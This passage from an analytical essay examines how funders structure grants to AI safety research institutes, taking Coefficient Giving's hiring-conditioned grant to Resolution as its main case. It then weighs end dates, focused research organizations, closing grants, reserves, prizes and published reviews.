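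The condition limits the risk of paying for an organization that never forms. Few people can lead this kind of research, and if Resolution can't hire them, Coefficient Giving can spend some or all of the $52 million elsewhere. A hiring freeze once left the same funder's money unspent at the Future of Humanity Institute. The condition also helps avoid buying too much computing power. Resolution plans no large training runs, and how much computing power it needs will depend on how good AI models become at research.

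The condition does little to prevent misdirection. Resolution could hire sixty excellent researchers, use all its chips, produce theories that don't apply to real AI systems, and still qualify for the extra money. By then it would also be harder to close, because more people would depend on it.

The base alone could fund Resolution for years. Suppose Resolution grows to 60 staff who cost $500,000 each per year, an invented figure that allows for its promise to pay well above nonprofit norms. Its payroll would then be $30 million a year. If two-thirds of the base, or $72 million, went to staff, it would cover 2.4 years of that payroll. It would last longer in practice because hiring takes time. The grant agreement may contain other terms, but the announcement mentions none that depend on research results.

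Resolution's structure offers more protection against a wrong agenda. It describes its research as a set of bets, "all of which could fail". A few research directors will each control the direction and hiring of one area, so Geoffrey Irving could close a failing area without closing the institute. If five areas each had an independent 30% chance of producing something valuable, the chance of at least one success would be 83%. But the areas share some assumptions, such as that theory about simplified systems will be useful for real ones, and if that assumption is wrong, several areas will fail together.

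Resolution's leaders also have less reason than most to hide bad news. They want to find obstacles to alignment as well as solutions, and they stayed outside the AI companies partly so they could publicize any obstacles they found.

Other groups may lose staff to Resolution. It acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may make the shortage worse. Tying $52 million to hiring gives it another reason to recruit such researchers, and it doesn't plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring. A small part of its base funding will go to other groups as grants, but a grant can't quickly replace a lead researcher.

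Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. Resolution intends to raise money from several sources once it has shown that partly automated research works, and in its launch post it described preparing to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million. New donors could require the research results that the present condition does not, but in a funding surge they might be competing to give and so be less able to insist on them.

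Coefficient Giving could have held back some money until outside researchers had reviewed each area after 18 months. The reviewers would only have needed to judge whether an area's director had changed course when the evidence called for it, not whether the area had succeeded. The review would have taken some time, but it need not have delayed the start. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, less than half the time ARIA gave its teams to write proposals.

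### How often funders keep to an end date

A fixed end date makes closing the default, so people who want an organization to continue have to argue for it. Most of the evidence comes from foundations that plan to spend all their money and close. Ostrower's *Limited Life Foundations* (2009) drew on a survey of 850 American foundations with staff, 70 of which had such plans. She also interviewed ten that had been undecided in the survey. Five years later, three had chosen to close eventually, three to continue forever and two to spend part of their endowment, while two were still undecided.

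Nobody seems to have counted how many foundations with a planned end date kept to it. Dale (2025), in *More Foundations Opt for Planned Lifespans and Spend-Down Strategies*, says such data are hard to find and found little research beyond case studies and foundations' own reports. In one survey, the share of family foundations spending down rose from 9% to 13% in five years, but those foundations had not yet finished, so the survey could not measure whether they kept to their end dates.

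Atlantic Philanthropies is the best-known foundation to have given away all its money. In 2002 its founder, Chuck Feeney, set 2016 as the deadline for doing so, according to *A new generation seeks to give it all away now*. The foundation gave away more than $8 billion and closed in 2020. Cases like this probably make end dates look more reliable than they are, because a foundation that closes on time attracts attention, while one that drops its end date may not announce it.

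Ostrower's survey gives only modest support to the claim by Atlantic's president that a limited life "does concentrate the mind". Foundations that planned to close differed little from the rest in most of their grantmaking, and an interviewee who had worked with two of them said that nobody could have distinguished them from other foundations in their day-to-day work.

End dates are also easier to enforce on a foundation than on a research group, because a foundation has to stop once it has spent all its money, while a research group whose grant runs out can look for another donor. The Maintainers, a network of people interested in upkeep and repair, continued after its grant period ended in 2025. The network's *Concluding the Grant Funded Period* describes how its two co-directors stepped back and its members chose to go on at a smaller scale, though long-term funding was uncertain. That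 seems a good outcome, since a small network costs little to keep.

Some work needs more time than an end date allows. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What is more urgent than today* quotes an expert who argues that some problems need steady funding over generations, especially when governments lose interest. In AI safety, the strength of this objection depends on timelines. A five-year limit does little harm to a slow research agenda if superintelligence arrives in three years, but could end useful work if superintelligence takes twenty.

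A funder can also set an end date for its spending in one area without closing anything. The Kresge Foundation ran a climate programme from 2014 to 2018, according to the Johnson Center, a philanthropy research centre. When Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, it called the increase a "one-off surge rather than a new steady state". A similar warning that funding is temporary would give AI safety groups a reason to avoid long commitments such as ten-year leases.

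### Institutes with a limited life

Focused research organizations are temporary nonprofits that each build one tool or dataset that universities and companies have little reason to build. According to Marblestone and Gamick's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, each has 10–30 staff, a budget of $20–50 million and a term of three to seven years. Marblestone and Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to launch these organizations. By autumn 2025 the first few were only just reaching the end of their terms, so they have little track record yet.

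One of them, Lean FRO, develops Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It announced a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining by July 2028 (Lean FRO, 2023). According to its second-year plan, it aims to hand over to a permanent foundation like those for the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system. The end date therefore applies to the institute, and the software should outlast it.

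Lean's developers have been quick to change plans. In September 2026, Lean FRO switched from yearly to six-month plans because its field was changing too fast. It also decided not to build debugging tools that users often asked for, since AI agents were already good at finding and fixing bugs.

Convergent learned that milestones can be too rigid. It first copied DARPA, the American military research agency, by setting numerical targets years ahead, but teams couldn't predict which targets would matter. It now advises teams to keep a clear long-term aim, revise near-term goals several times a year, and schedule points at which they test the project's basic premise and may abandon it. This avoids rewarding a team for results that are easy to show but no longer useful. But a team that revises its own goals can also change them to match whatever it has achieved. Convergent sits on the institutes'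 boards and can object to such changes, while a distant donor can't.

Marblestone and Gamick had expected temporary jobs to put off good scientists, but they have recruited heads of university departments and people who helped found major corporate laboratories. They still struggle to match technology companies for some highly paid jobs. They founded the model, so they have reason to be positive about it, and their account leaves out people who never applied. Keeping staff may be hardest near the end. A study of closing foundations, reported by ThinkAdvisor (2017), lists keeping people motivated and in their jobs among the tasks they face. If finding a new job takes three months of someone's attention, that is a quarter of a one-year contract but 5% of a five-year one.

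Staged payment also works poorly for temporary institutes. Marblestone and Gamick found it so hard to raise money midway that they try to secure most of the budget at the start. A single funder could solve this by committing the whole sum and releasing the later part after a review.

In AI safety, the model suits work with a definite product, such as a set of tests or a secure computing system. ARIA and Convergent chose five teams from nearly 100 applications for a six-month residency, and one of the teams' ideas is hardware for governing AI. The model is less suited to developing a theory of how superintelligent systems reason, because such a theory has no obvious point at which it is finished and can be handed over.

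### Paying for an orderly end

Staff resist closure partly because much of the harm falls on them. A closing grant pays them while they finish their work, pass on their data and look for jobs. Six months of this would cost $2 million for a 20-person institute that spends $4 million a year. A funder could promise the money at the start and pay it only if the institute closes, so that its leaders would have less to fear from admitting failure.

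Foundations have some experience of leaving gradually. The Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund will close its grant programmes in 2028 and keep its main ones at their current level until then, according to *An Important Message from the Board of Directors*. When the WEM Foundation closed in 2023, many groups received the largest gifts in their history, and some bought or renovated buildings. Dale notes that critics object most to sudden exits that leave grantees no time to plan. These cases are weak evidence that closing grants would make a failing group more willing to stop, because the funders were closing and their grantees were not.

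Someone has to set aside money to pay for closing an institute. If ten institutes each hold $2 million for this, $20 million sits idle. A shared fund could be smaller. If each institute has an independent 10% chance of closing in a given year, $6 million would cover all the closures in about 99 years out of 100. But a crash in AI share prices could close most of the institutes at once, and the fund would cover only three of them.

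Reserves also lose value if AI advances before they are spent. At 4% interest, $2 million grows to about $2.16 million in two years. If a dollar of safety work does 20% less good each year because there is less time for it to influence AI systems, the reserve will then do only as much good as about $1.4 million spent today. The chance to buy cheap AI labour later offsets some of this loss. Reserves may still be worth having, since savings gave MIRI time to admit that its research had failed, but a reserve covering six months of spending is much easier to justify than one covering three years.

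### Prizes and published reviews

A prize pays for a result and doesn't create an organization that someone may later have to close. Manifund complains that funders base grants on what a project costs instead of what it is worth, and a prize can be based on what the result is worth. But competitors have to cover their own costs first. A team that would spend $200,000 on a 20% chance of winning needs a prize of $1 million to break even on average, and it needs savings in case it loses. The Moonshots competition reduces this problem by paying its teams before the final award.

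Prizes also need a result that judges can recognize, such as a method that catches deceptive models in a hidden test. There is little evidence on how well prizes work in alignment research, where feedback is weak. A badly chosen prize misdirects everyone who competes for it, but usually only until the deadline.

Published reviews make other terms harder to evade. GiveWell publishes its reasons for a grant along with the budget, and Lean FRO states in its plans what it expects to finish in the next six months. Anyone can later compare these with what happened. ARIA's explanation of its cancelled award is similarly useful to other funders because it includes the prediction about AI progress that proved wrong.

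Funders can make predictions and set stopping conditions too. Coefficient Giving could publish what it expects Resolution to have learned by the end of 2028, and which findings would lead it to stop funding an area. Without that record, its grantmakers will have to judge their own $160 million decision from memory.
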